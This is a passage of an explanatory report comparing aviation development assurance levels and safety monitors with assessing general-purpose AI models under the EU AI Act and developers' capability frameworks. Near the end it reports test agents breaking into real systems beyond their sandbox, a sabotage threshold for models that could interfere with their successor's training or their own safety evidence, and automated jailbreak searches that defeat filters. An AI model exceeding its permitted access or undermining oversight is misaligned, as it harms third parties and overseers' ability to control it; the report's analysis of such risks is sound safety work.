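The FAA has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience, but the roadmap is a plan for developing methods, not a way to get a system approved. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

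### How a monitor changes the level a network needs

Suppose the runway-finding network steers an automatic landing. If it places the runway too close, the aircraft could hit the ground before reaching it, which is catastrophic. If no other system would catch the mistake, the network needs level A, and EASA would not accept it.

Engineers could add a conventional monitor that compares the network's estimate of position with one from satellite navigation and makes the aircraft abandon the landing if the two differ by more than 20 metres. The aircraft would then hit the ground only if the network is wrong and the monitor misses the error. If the network and monitor are independent, engineers can use Option 1, with the monitor at level A and the network at level C.

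EASA does not list the permitted combinations, but applying its ceilings to the usual assignment table gives these results for supervised learning:

| Failure condition | Network alone | Network with independent conventional protection |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A, not accepted | C, with the protection at A |
| Hazardous | B, not accepted | D with the protection at B, or both at C |
| Major | C | D with the protection at D, or a level set by the network's own effects with the protection at C |
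| Minor | D | A level set by the network's own effects, with the protection at D |

Option 2 is unavailable for catastrophic failure conditions because it would put the network at level B. Unsupervised learning cannot be used in any member of the set for such a condition, because every member needs at least level C and EASA allows unsupervised learning only up to level D.

The network's other failures still matter. If it often causes the aircraft to abandon good landings, the extra work for the crew may itself be a major failure condition. The monitor does not protect against this because it triggers each go-around.

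Where engineers put the monitor also matters. EASA groups a learned model with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, and calls the group an AI/ML constituent. It doesn't currently allow engineers to use one item in the group to justify a lower level for another. A monitor can therefore justify a lower level for the network only if it is outside the group and has its own sources of information. A confidence score that the network calculates for itself would be a poor substitute, since a misleading image can produce a wrong answer with a high score.

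A limiter protects the aircraft by capping what the network can do. If it keeps the network's steering corrections so small that a wrong one has only major effects, the network can be at level C, with the limiter at level A. Boeing did the reverse with MCAS when it raised the limit on stabilizer movement. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), advises that system-level design choices can make the AI element less critical, and recommends fixed models in a defined ODD for early projects.

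EASA also has a second, separate use for monitors. If a developer can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or for explaining the model's outputs, EASA may accept a monitor with a conventional backup to mitigate the remaining risk. It does not accept one as a substitute for a complete safety assessment.

### How much the test results can support

A simple calculation shows why level C is a plausible upper limit. Suppose the runway-finding network makes a serious error on 2 in every 1,000 images during development, and its engineers can show that the rate on new images will be at most 1 in 1,000 higher. They would then cautiously estimate a rate of 3 in 1,000 in service. With one landing per flight hour and one critical image per landing, that is 3 serious errors per 1,000 flight hours. The limit for a major failure condition is 1 per 100,000 flight hours, so the network alone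 exceeds it by a factor of 300.

The engineers might require two successive images to give the same answer. If errors on the two images were independent, both would be wrong 0.003 × 0.003 = 9 × 10⁻⁶ of the time, just inside the limit. But the camera takes the second image a fraction of a second later, of the same runway in the same light, so an error on the first may recur on the second. If a tenth of the errors recur, both images are wrong 0.003 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, which is 30 times the limit. EASA tells developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated, and warns that bounds on error describe averages. A network with a good average could still fail on nearly every approach into a low sun.

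Testing can in principle show that a network meets the limit for major failure conditions, since a good simulator might provide most of the 460,000 failure-free landings that the earlier formula requires. Testing cannot show that a network or ordinary level A software meets the limit for catastrophic failure conditions.

Regulators accept level A software because people have reviewed its requirements, design and code, and checked each against the one before. A neural network has much less that people can review, so the argument for accepting it depends more on test results.

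### Can a network ever reach level A or B?

Sceptics can point out that nobody has written down, pixel by pixel, what counts as a runway, so reviewers have no exact requirement to check the network against. More data would improve the network but would not supply that requirement. EASA says that current technology may not meet some of the agency's own objectives.

The other view is that some networks allow evidence that ordinary testing can't provide. The standard example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The original system looks up its advice in about 2 gigabytes of tables. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, to reproduce the tables in under 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues then used a mathematical solver to check the networks against ten rules (*Reluplex*, 2017). One rule was that a network must not advise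 "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

A successful check of this kind covers every input in the stated range, including any that testing would miss. The solver proved some of the rules, found inputs that broke others, and ran out of time on the rest. Where a proof failed, a designer could keep the original table instead of using the networks.

ACAS Xu was a favourable case, because the tables give an exact answer to compare with and the networks have only five inputs each. The camera network has neither advantage. Proving that small changes in brightness never alter its answer would be useful, but would not show that the answer was right. Networks that replace an existing calculation therefore look like much better candidates for a high assurance level than networks that interpret images, although the industry most wants help with image recognition.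 Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give seeing in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Developers of image networks have so far used redundancy. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes a network that finds and reads airport signs. Its developers aimed for level D with an earlier version, then added a second, dissimilar network to reach level C. This fits Option 2, but it has the problem that Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. A faded sign is hard for any network to read, and two networks that learned from similar photographs may both misread it. Under EASA's current limits, the two networks would have to be in separate constituents before either could have a lower level.

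EASA says it will revisit its ceilings as experience grows. The proposed Issue 3 may also loosen the link between hazard and level. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its required level reduced by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. An EASA board would judge each case.

There is a reasonable case for this reduction, since a network that prevents many collisions and causes a few could save lives even if it doesn't meet its assurance level. But the method has always set levels by the worst effect of a mistake, with no credit for benefits. Applicants would also have to prove a net benefit before the system has flown much, and that kind of evidence is already scarce.

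### Language models

Issue 2 of the concept paper left large language models for later. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, from November 2025, listed them under hybrid AI, a category for systems that combine machine learning and symbolic reasoning. Avionics and Testing Innovations reports that NPA 2025-07 also leaves generative AI for a later stage.

According to mefby, the proposed Issue 3 now allows ready-made models, such as language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of performance. It still excludes systems that could do any task, because general AI "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

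The 2024 text already contained objectives that would be hard to meet with a language model. A company that buys a trained model has to confirm that the model's functions suit the component's requirements, analyse the functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them. If a network recognises 80 kinds of object and the component needs only one, engineers can disconnect the other 79 outputs. A language model has no separate output for each skill. It uses the same weights to phrase a radio call, write poetry and give medical advice, so there is no obvious part to disconnect.

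Some recent research uses language models to support engineering work. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) describes a tool for handling certification documents. Neither this tool nor the hazard-scenario tool mentioned earlier gives a language model a function on an aircraft, so neither is evidence about what development assurance level a language model could reach there.

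An office tool can still affect safety, for example by leaving a failure condition out of an FHA. EASA proposes to judge such tools by how much people rely on them. If someone fully and independently checks the output, the tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it can be trusted for the task). If a safety-related activity depends on the unchecked output, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. The same language model could therefore need no qualification in one department and extensive qualification in another, depending on how thoroughly its output is checked.

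## Can a required level be derived for a general-purpose AI model?

A general-purpose AI model has no required level of its own, because the aviation method depends on facts that exist only once somebody has built the model into a system. Engineers can derive a level for the model within each system, and that level can be anywhere from A to E. The supplier of a wheel-speed program faces a similar difficulty, but can assume one likely system and develop the program for that. A company that releases a general-purpose model would have to assume thousands of systems, including many that nobody has thought of yet.

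### Where each step stops

An aviation assessment starts with a list of functions. The EU AI Act, reproduced with its latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The developer can list popular tasks, such as drafting, translation and programming. But a customer can find a new use after release without changing the model, and nobody will have assessed the hazards of that use.

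The developer could instead list the ways an answer to any question can go wrong. This works for a system with one job, such as the FAA's windshear example. For a language model, the list might be no answer, a late answer, a wrong answer and an unrequested answer. Anyone could write this nearly complete list before release, but it contains no failure conditions. A failure condition affects people, and a wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

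Severity is the next obstacle, because it depends on how the model is used. Suppose the model sometimes drops a decimal point and writes 15 instead of 1.5. In an advertisement for a kettle, this produces an absurd capacity of 15 litres, but in a prescription it gives a patient ten times the right dose. Someone who has only the model can count the dropped decimal points but can't give them a severity class.

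A cautious assessor might assume the worst. If L(*s*) is the level the model needs in system *s*, and S is the set of all systems that anyone might build with it, then

required level = the strictest L(*s*) for any *s* in S

The required level is A if S contains even one system in which the model alone could kill several people. The same reasoning gives level A to a spreadsheet program or an ordinary processor, so it doesn't separate dangerous components from harmless ones. The developer could shrink S by forbidding some uses in the licence, but this lowers the required level only if customers obey.

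The last obstacle is architecture, because a model on its own has no backup, monitor or limiter, and nobody knows whether it will ever have one. Engineers therefore can't identify its functional failure sets or use Options 1 and 2.

The lack of a required level does not make a model dangerous. The model may work perfectly well in a given product, but its buyer has no derived requirement to check it against. A commenter on the forum post *systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares such a model to a metal rod in a car. The car is as safe whether or not a standard for such rods exists, but using the rod without one would be unwise.

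### One model in three systems

Suppose three organisations use the same language model. A shop uses it to draft advertisements for garden furniture. One hospital has it propose drug doses, which an independent program checks. Another hospital lets it set doses with no check.

Aviation's severity classes are defined for aircraft and don't fit hospitals perfectly. A catastrophic failure condition normally involves two or more deaths, so the death of one patient would fit the hazardous class better. But a mistake about a drug can affect every patient who receives the drug until someone notices the mistake. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes a scale for general-purpose models, based on a US military standard, that puts any death in the top class. The example therefore treats a dangerous dose as catastrophic.

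**Advertisements.** If the model drops a decimal point, the shop advertises a chair at the wrong price. This has no safety effect, so the model needs only level E. But the aviation scale measures little besides physical danger, while Khlaaf's second-highest class includes discrimination or manipulation that may cause mental or physical harm. If the shop also used the model to write job advertisements, and the wording discouraged older applicants, the harm might be rated serious on Khlaaf's scale, but the model would still need only level E on the aviation scale.

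Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and proposes a dose, which a limiter then checks. The limiter is a conventional program that takes the patient's weight directly from the hospital's records and calculates a permitted range from written rules. If the usual dose is 0.1 mg per kilogram and the limiter allows 25% either side, a 60 kg patient can receive 4.5 to 7.5 mg. The limiter would block a proposal of 60 mg and pass the case to a pharmacist.

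A dangerous dose now reaches the patient only if the model proposes it and the limiter fails to block it. The model and the limiter are the two members of a functional failure set. If they are independent, Option 1 allows level A for the limiter and level C for the model.

This holds only if the model's mistakes have no worse than major effects while the limiter is working. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys needs 4.6 mg and the model proposes 7.4 mg, about 60% too much, which the limiter allows. If such a dose could kill, the model is the only member of a set for a catastrophic failure condition and needs level A despite the limiter. The model also needs level A if the limiter enforces a maximum but no minimum and a missed dose could be fatal. The hospital could narrow the permitted range, but this leaves less for the model to determine, and if the range shrinks to a single value, the limiter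 sets the dose.

If the model sends its dose straight to an infusion pump with no check, it is the only member of its failure set, so it needs level A.

| System | Worst effect of a mistake in the model | Functional failure set | Lowest level for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | No safety effect | None | E |
| Doses with a limiter | Catastrophic, if the limiter also fails | Model and limiter | C, with the limiter at A |
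| Doses with no check | Catastrophic | Model alone | A |

If the hospitals instead classed a dangerous dose as hazardous, the unchecked model would need level B. The checked model would still need level C if a wrong dose within the permitted range could have major effects.

The table gives the level each system requires, which the model may not be able to reach. Under EASA's current limit on assurance levels for machine learning, the second hospital could not use its design, however well the model scored in tests.

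### Why a second copy is not a backup

Suppose the first hospital replaces its limiter with a second copy of the model and instructs it to check the first copy's doses. Both copies have the same weights, so they also have the same factual errors, even though the failure set still appears to have two members. If the model has learned the dose of a rare drug in milligrams when it should be in micrograms, one copy will propose a dose a thousand times too high and the other may well approve it.

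The hospital therefore can't claim item development independence, and a mistake in the shared model is enough to cause the failure condition by itself. The failure set has only one member, the shared model, which goes back to level A. Brakes and thrust reversers that rely on the same ground-sensing program have the same problem.

The hospital might object that proposing a dose and checking one are different functions. There is something in this. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a second copy could catch a slip that the first made by chance. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases, and a truly independent checker would miss one in 1,000 of those. A dangerous dose would then get through once in a million cases. If 20% of the dangerous doses come from beliefs that both copies share, the rate is about

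0.2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 5,000 cases

This is 200 times worse than with an independent checker, but five times better than with no checker. The hospital therefore has a good reason to keep the second copy, but it can't use that copy to justify a lower level.

A model from another company would have different weights, which should help. But both companies probably trained their models on much of the same text, and notes that are hard for one model to interpret may be hard for the other. The hospital would have to show that the two models are independent, which is difficult if their developers keep the training data private. Independence is easier to show for the limiter, because a pharmacist can read its rules and trace each one to a source. But the limiter might not be independent either if a programmer had asked the same model to write its dose table.

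Shared models are harder to spot when they are inside different companies' products. A hospital might buy its dosing software from one supplier and its pharmacy-checking software from another, without knowing that both use the same model. Each supplier could wrongly assume, when assessing its own product, that the other's is an independent backup. An update from the model's developer could also introduce a new mistake into both products on the same day. The hospital can avoid this only if it knows which model, and which version, each product uses.

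### The argument for assessing systems

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, reaches much the same conclusion from safety engineering. General-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, and Khlaaf says this makes their risk and safety "intractable" to evaluate because they have so many applications. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because even a risk shared by several uses can have different causes and consequences in each.

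To make this practical, Khlaaf extends the operational design domain from driverless cars to AI systems in general. For each hazard, assessors record the application, the people involved, where in the system the hazard arises, any protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. In one entry, a skin cancer classifier was trained on data that did not properly represent the whole population, so it is more likely to miss cancer when a clinic uses it on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical and probable. An assessor who looked only at the classifier's average accuracy could overlook it.

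The paper also distinguishes safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm a system can do while meeting its requirements. MCAS is an example, because the software did what Boeing had specified. A perfectly aligned model could still be part of a badly designed dosing system.

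Khlaaf's objection to fault trees is less convincing. Khlaaf calls them unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for random hardware failures, while a model's failures come from its design. This criticism is fair for fault trees that contain failure rates, but the dosing example needs only a tree without probabilities, like the authorities' error fault tree for the flaps. Likelihood is the harder problem, because a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf leaves that problem for future research.

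The best-known version of the argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline. It is malicious because of the web page behind the link, which is never part of the model's input. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, have to be outside the model.

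In the phishing example, the model lacks information while someone is using it, whereas in an aviation hazard assessment, the engineers lack information before anyone has used the system. Even if a hospital gave its dosing model every relevant fact about a patient, engineers would still have to ask what happens when the model gets the dose wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are writing mainly about misuse and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

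Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider alignment or adversarial testing useless. A requirement can also come from the system but be met in the model. For example, the confusion between micrograms and milligrams becomes deadly only in a hospital's system, but if the developer corrects it in the model, every hospital benefits.

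Another version appears in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post about a program that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The post argues that if the system permits only the outputs "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", worries about what a very intelligent model might do there are misplaced. Restricting the outputs makes the hazard assessment much easier, because the list of things the system can do is fixed, but it doesn't limit how severe a failure can be. A model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" when asked about a dose also has two possible outputs, and a wrong "safe" can kill a patient.

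Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. This objection is harder to answer with the dosing example, because the danger depends largely on what a model can help people do. Some developers have set capability thresholds for that reason.

### How the EU AI Act fills the gap

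According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. So European law doesn't try to derive a level for a model from its possible uses.

A system's risk class depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system can be high-risk in two ways:

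- Under Article 6(1), it is itself a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.
- Under Article 6(2), its use appears in a list in Annex III, subject to exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use. The garden furniture advertisements would probably not be high-risk, but the dosing systems probably would be if medical device law requires an outside assessment.

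The Act has much coarser grades than aviation's method. A dosing system stays in the high-risk class even if it has an independent limiter, and the Act has no rule for converting the system's class into a stricter or looser grade for the model inside it.

The EU AI Act deals with general-purpose models mostly by requiring companies to share information. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that plan to build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs.

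Article 25 can also shift responsibility. Suppose a recruitment agency uses a general-purpose chatbot sold for office work to rank job applicants. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose and makes it a high-risk system, so the agency takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate, which includes sharing known failure modes and giving access for testing. A company that uses a model to build and sell its own high-risk system is the provider from the start, so its duties don't depend on this rule.

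The original provider is exempt from this duty to cooperate if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency would then have all the duties of a provider, but under this rule it could not demand the information it needs to fulfil them. In aviation, a company in that position would have to find the evidence elsewhere or choose another component.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was due to take effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). These are the main dates in the European Parliament briefing:

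| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers, including documentation | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so the transfer of duties probably starts on the two later dates. For some products, including aircraft, the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to the legislation covering that product.

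The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The definition also includes any component whose failure would endanger health and safety. This second criterion is closer to aviation, where the effect of a failure sets the level, whatever the manufacturer intended. A dosing model should therefore still be a safety component even if its supplier describes it as a convenience feature.

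One of the Act's bans extends beyond a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made to produce such images, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The European Union's suggested safeguards include training a model to refuse, which supports Cullen's view that some measures belong at the model level.

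### What model tests can add to a system assessment

Suppose the developer gives its model 10,000 dosing questions and it answers them all correctly. The formula used earlier for failure-free testing then gives an error rate of at most 4.6 in 10,000, with 99% confidence. A hospital that makes 500 dosing decisions a day could still see a wrong dose about every four days. This limit holds only if the questions resemble the hospital's own cases. If the developer took them from a textbook and the hospital treats premature babies, the true rate could be much higher.

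The limiter determines how many of those wrong doses reach a patient. If it blocks 99% of them, one gets through about every 14 months. The developer can't measure the share blocked, because it doesn't have the limiter. The hospital would also struggle to measure it using the developer's results, since a perfect score includes no wrong doses to test the limiter on. The hospital would have to invent some, and those might be easier to catch than the model's real mistakes.

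For this reason, a list of known mistakes can be more useful to the hospital than a high score. If the developer reports that the model sometimes confuses micrograms and milligrams, the hospital can write a rule for the limiter that catches this error, then test it. The developer can also report how often the model gives different answers to the same question, and how much its answers change when the question is reworded. These findings should apply to the hospital's system if it uses the same version of the model with similar instructions.

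Bad test results can be enough to rule out a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that studying models makes sense when people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice, and they cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. A hospital that saw similar results for dosing questions could reject the model without designing a system first. Good results would not be enough to accept the model, because the hospital would still have to find out what the remaining mistakes would do to its patients.

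The developer's tests also can't show how low the error rate needs to be. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider must test a high-risk system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. An error rate of 4.6 in 10,000 might be excellent for describing garden chairs but unacceptable for an infusion pump. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the hospital can't assume the measured rate still holds, so it has to repeat the tests its safety case depends on.

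## Which hazards of a general-purpose model can be assessed before its uses are known?

A developer can assess a hazard before the model's uses are known if the hazard comes mainly from what the model is able to do. For example, a model that can break into a well-defended company network is dangerous wherever a criminal can get access to it, because the criminal will build a system around it to do harm. The severity of a dosing error, by contrast, depends on the dosing system, so a developer can't assess it until somebody has designed that system.

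Assuming the worst possible use would give level A to everything, even spreadsheets. Developers avoid this by asking how much difference the model makes. Losing a spreadsheet, for instance, would hardly hinder a team that wanted to make a biological weapon. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses whether a model could replace expertise that a well-funded weapons team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline like that, a new model would seem harmless whenever a rival's model already offered the same help.

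Some of these hazards also arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Aviation engineers can usually finish a preliminary safety assessment before the aircraft is built, whereas a model can do harm while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

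### From a harm to a safeguard

The leading developers have published frameworks for these hazards: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company names a severe harm, such as a biological attack with mass casualties, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has committed to adding safeguards. It then tests new models against that threshold.

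When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024, it said its researchers set thresholds by looking for ways a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to that harm.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model at the lower "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

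A developer may have to act before it knows which level its model has reached. In August 2026, while still testing the model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security to suit a model at that level.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. A third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. The fourth, the only one with a numerical test, covers automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if the effective computing power behind AI had been growing 9-fold each year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth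 each year (9 × 9).

### The frameworks beside an FHA

| Step | Functional hazard assessment | Capability framework |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | All the aircraft's functions | A few severe harms |
| What analysts grade | How bad each failure condition would be | How much the model could contribute to a harm already judged severe |
| Main evidence | Judgement of engineers and pilots, with some simulator tests | Tests of a trained model |
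| Result | A level that engineers pass down to systems and items | Safeguards around the model, or an argument that the risk is low |

Google DeepMind's search for paths to severe harm is much closer to a fault tree than to an ordinary benchmark. The search and the fault tree both start from harm to people and work back towards the component, whereas a benchmark gives a score without defining what score would be dangerous.

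A capability threshold measures how much a model could contribute to a harm, not how severe the harm is, because developers choose harms that are already catastrophic. In aviation's terms, a model that crosses a threshold becomes a member of a functional failure set for a catastrophic failure condition. The other members are the safeguards that should stop an attack, and the attacker takes the place of the random fault.

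In aviation, a worse failure condition means stricter development of the function itself, whereas a model that crosses a threshold mostly gets protection built around it: filters on requests and answers, checks on who may use it, and security against theft of its weights. These safeguards serve the same purpose as the limiter that checked the hospital's doses. The frameworks cover the rigour of the training itself in less detail, although at its automated research threshold Anthropic recommends a strong argument that training has not given the model dangerous goals.

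The short list of harms also leaves out nearly everything an ordinary customer would put in a hazard assessment. For example, no threshold covers a model that drops decimal points, even if many hospitals use it. Anthropic deals with other kinds of harm in separate policies.

Anthropic's table has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its sabotage threshold depends partly on usage. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. The hazard then depends on a system that the developer knows well because it built it. Anthropic can list what its internal agents are allowed to change, who reviews their code and which monitors watch them. It could carry out something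 close to an FHA for that use long before it knows what any customer will do with the model.

### A worked example: breaking into a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a good example on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which gives these results:

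| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition best because the models had to find their own route into a protected network.

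The evidence for the first condition is thinner. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. OpenAI's rule requires only one of the two conditions, so the thinner evidence doesn't undermine the rating.

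Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to establish a dangerous ability. If the true success rate were below 68%, the chance of that result would be less than 1%, assuming the runs were independent. Twelve failures would have been much less informative, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time still has more than a 1% chance of failing 12 times in a row. Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker can keep trying. To show with 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 4,600 consecutive failures. At $168 a run, that would cost over $770,000 and cover only this one network.

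AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, with no defenders responding to the attack, and with some extra starting access caused by a setup error. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable and matches aviation practice, in which designers assume that any single protection can fail and then look at what the rest of the system would do. But the lack of defenders and the extra access make it harder to predict what would happen at a real company.

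What the public can get out of a model has to be measured separately from the model's ability, because a single ability score would hide differences in how versions respond. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often versions of an earlier model answered requests connected with advanced cybersecurity work. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, a version for approved defenders answered 2%, and the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. The developer decides who gets which version, so the hazard depends partly on the release plan and not only on the weights.

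### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU AI Act has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

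As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would exceed that total in less than 12 days. The European Commission can also put a model in the class by decision, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

The computing threshold is useful because a developer knows how much computation went into training before anyone has tested or used the model. But it measures only the computation used, so a developer that finds a more efficient method could produce a more dangerous model below the threshold. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, but a poor substitute for examining them. Aviation has no real equivalent, since it doesn't assign a program level A for being expensive to write.

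Developers in the class must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers in terms of the model's capabilities and decides which tiers are acceptable.

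Under the code, companies can therefore use much of their own approach to comply with the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for laws in California and New York. However, the developer chooses where each tier begins, whereas an aircraft maker can't decide how many deaths count as catastrophic.

### Where the comparison breaks down

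Aviation safety assessment largely leaves out deliberate attempts to cause a crash. The FAA counts gusts, ice, bird strikes and cabin fires as external events, but its definition excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Separate standards, including DO-326 and DO-356, cover security. Misuse is central to the AI frameworks, so they have to cover both safety and security.

Backups protect less well against an attacker than against accidental failures, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, only one in 1,000 accidental ones gets through. But an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings, each with the same independent chance, has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that wording, called a jailbreak, or post it online. AISI reported in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks,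 which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A second filter may help less than expected if the same wording can get past both.

Aviation's treatment of hidden failures still applies well to general-purpose models. The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it when it happens, and gives special attention to latent failures that could combine with another failure to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest safety document, says Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests or answers. An aircraft engineer would ask how often somebody checks that the classifier works, because it gives no protection if it has failed without anyone noticing.

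Unlike in aviation, the hazard also depends on other companies. One manufacturer's bad brakes don't make another's aircraft less safe, but a criminal can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now says that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

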